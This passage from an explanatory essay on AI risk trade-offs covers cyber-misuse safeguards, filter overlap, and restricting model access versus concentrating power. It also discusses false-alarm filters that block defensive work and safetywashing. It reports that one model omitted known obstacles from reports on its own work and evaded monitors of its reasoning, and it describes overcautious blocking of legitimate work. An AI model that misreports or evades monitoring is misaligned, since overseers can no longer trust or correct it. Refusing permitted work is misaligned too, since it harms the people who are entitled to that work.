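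The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still answered the other 8.5%. OpenAI also has filters outside the model. If they independently caught nine in ten of the remaining requests, fewer than 1% would get through. If the jailbreaks that get past the model also get past the filters, the figure would stay near 8.5%. The overlap between failures matters as much here as it did for the five risks of 1%.

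GPT-6.2 Astra then did worse than its predecessor in several respects, which Mowshowitz lists from the system card. Its resistance to jailbreaks fell, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. On most other alignment tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating and thinks its extra monitoring has some value, but doesn't expect the monitoring to be enough when it matters most.

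His doubt is more serious for OpenAI's claim about the model's own unauthorised actions than for its claim about misuse. A filter that detects attack code can stop a criminal whether or not the model's reasoning is honest. Protection against unauthorised actions depends more on monitoring, which has become weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be safe enough against misuse even if OpenAI's evidence about its independent behaviour is insufficient.

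A commenter on the online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod that meets a safety standard and is used in a car. If the standard had never existed, the rod would be just as safe, but using it would be unwise. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra may turn out to be safe, but without a stated numerical limit, outsiders can't tell whether that would be because OpenAI's test was good or because the company was lucky.

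### Lowering one risk can raise another

Restricting access to a model is an obvious way to reduce misuse, but it also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that three versions of an OpenAI model answered:

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for the public | 1.5% |
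| The version for approved defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, the less restricted version | 95% |

Approval alone hardly helped a defender. Out of 1,000 such requests, the version for approved defenders answered 20 and the less restricted one answered 950. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its tools into products and services, so a small hospital may still benefit by paying one of them. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Google went further in September 2026 and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

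Each of these decisions probably reduces misuse, but each also gives a few organisations an ability that nobody else has. Suppose open access would lead to 20 serious attacks a year and restricted access to two. Suppose restriction also creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that somebody inside one of those organisations uses the model to seize power, the danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. A developer whose list of harms includes attacks but not concentrated power will count the 18 attacks prevented, miss the added risk, and conclude that restriction is clearly better.

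The danger is smaller if the restriction is short and many organisations have access. A head start of a few months lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can look for them, without giving anyone a lasting advantage. Developers can also restrict tasks instead of people. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters block riskier requests. This helps small defenders somewhat, although attackers can search the same code.

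A stricter filter doesn't always make people safer, because it can also block legitimate work. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Someone who starts 20 sessions a week could expect an interruption almost weekly. OpenAI warns that its extra checks may stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A false alarm is a nuisance to someone writing an essay, but it could delay people defending a hospital from a cyberattack by hours.

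Adding all risks into a single total lets a developer offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. This can be sensible when both risks are accidents that cost money, but no reduction in fraud would compensate a society for losing the ability to replace its rulers.

### Safetywashing

A developer can also make a system look safe overall by choosing which results to present. Critics call this safetywashing, after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023) applied the term to politics after the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, arguing that world leaders had lent legitimacy to technology companies and to a mistaken focus on the most advanced models.

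Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) defines the term as passing off an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. The researchers compared dozens of models on benchmarks presented as measures of safety and on measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability and training compute, so a developer could raise its safety score just by training a bigger model.

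Suppose a new version of a medical chatbot makes dangerous dosing errors 1% of the time, down from 4%, because it has more chemistry knowledge. The developer advertises the new version as four times safer. The same knowledge also makes it more useful to a poisoner, but the dosing benchmark doesn't test for that. The advertisement is therefore misleading about the chatbot's overall safety, even though it is accurate about dosing errors.

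One reply is that patients are still safer. They benefit from the right dose whether it came from safety research or from a larger model, and a benchmark doesn't become useless because better models do well on it. A correlation across many models doesn't prove that ability caused the improvement, since the developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety.

This reply works as a defence of the dosing result but not of the advertisement. Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, as a field of machine learning research, by goals that experiments can separate from general gains in ability. This definition, one of several in dispute, works better for judging research than for judging products. If models of a certain ability usually score 90 on a safety benchmark and a new one scores 96, the six extra points are a better measure of what its safety team achieved than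 the full score. A funder deciding whether to support the team should look at those six points, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the full score and the results for every other harm it cares about.
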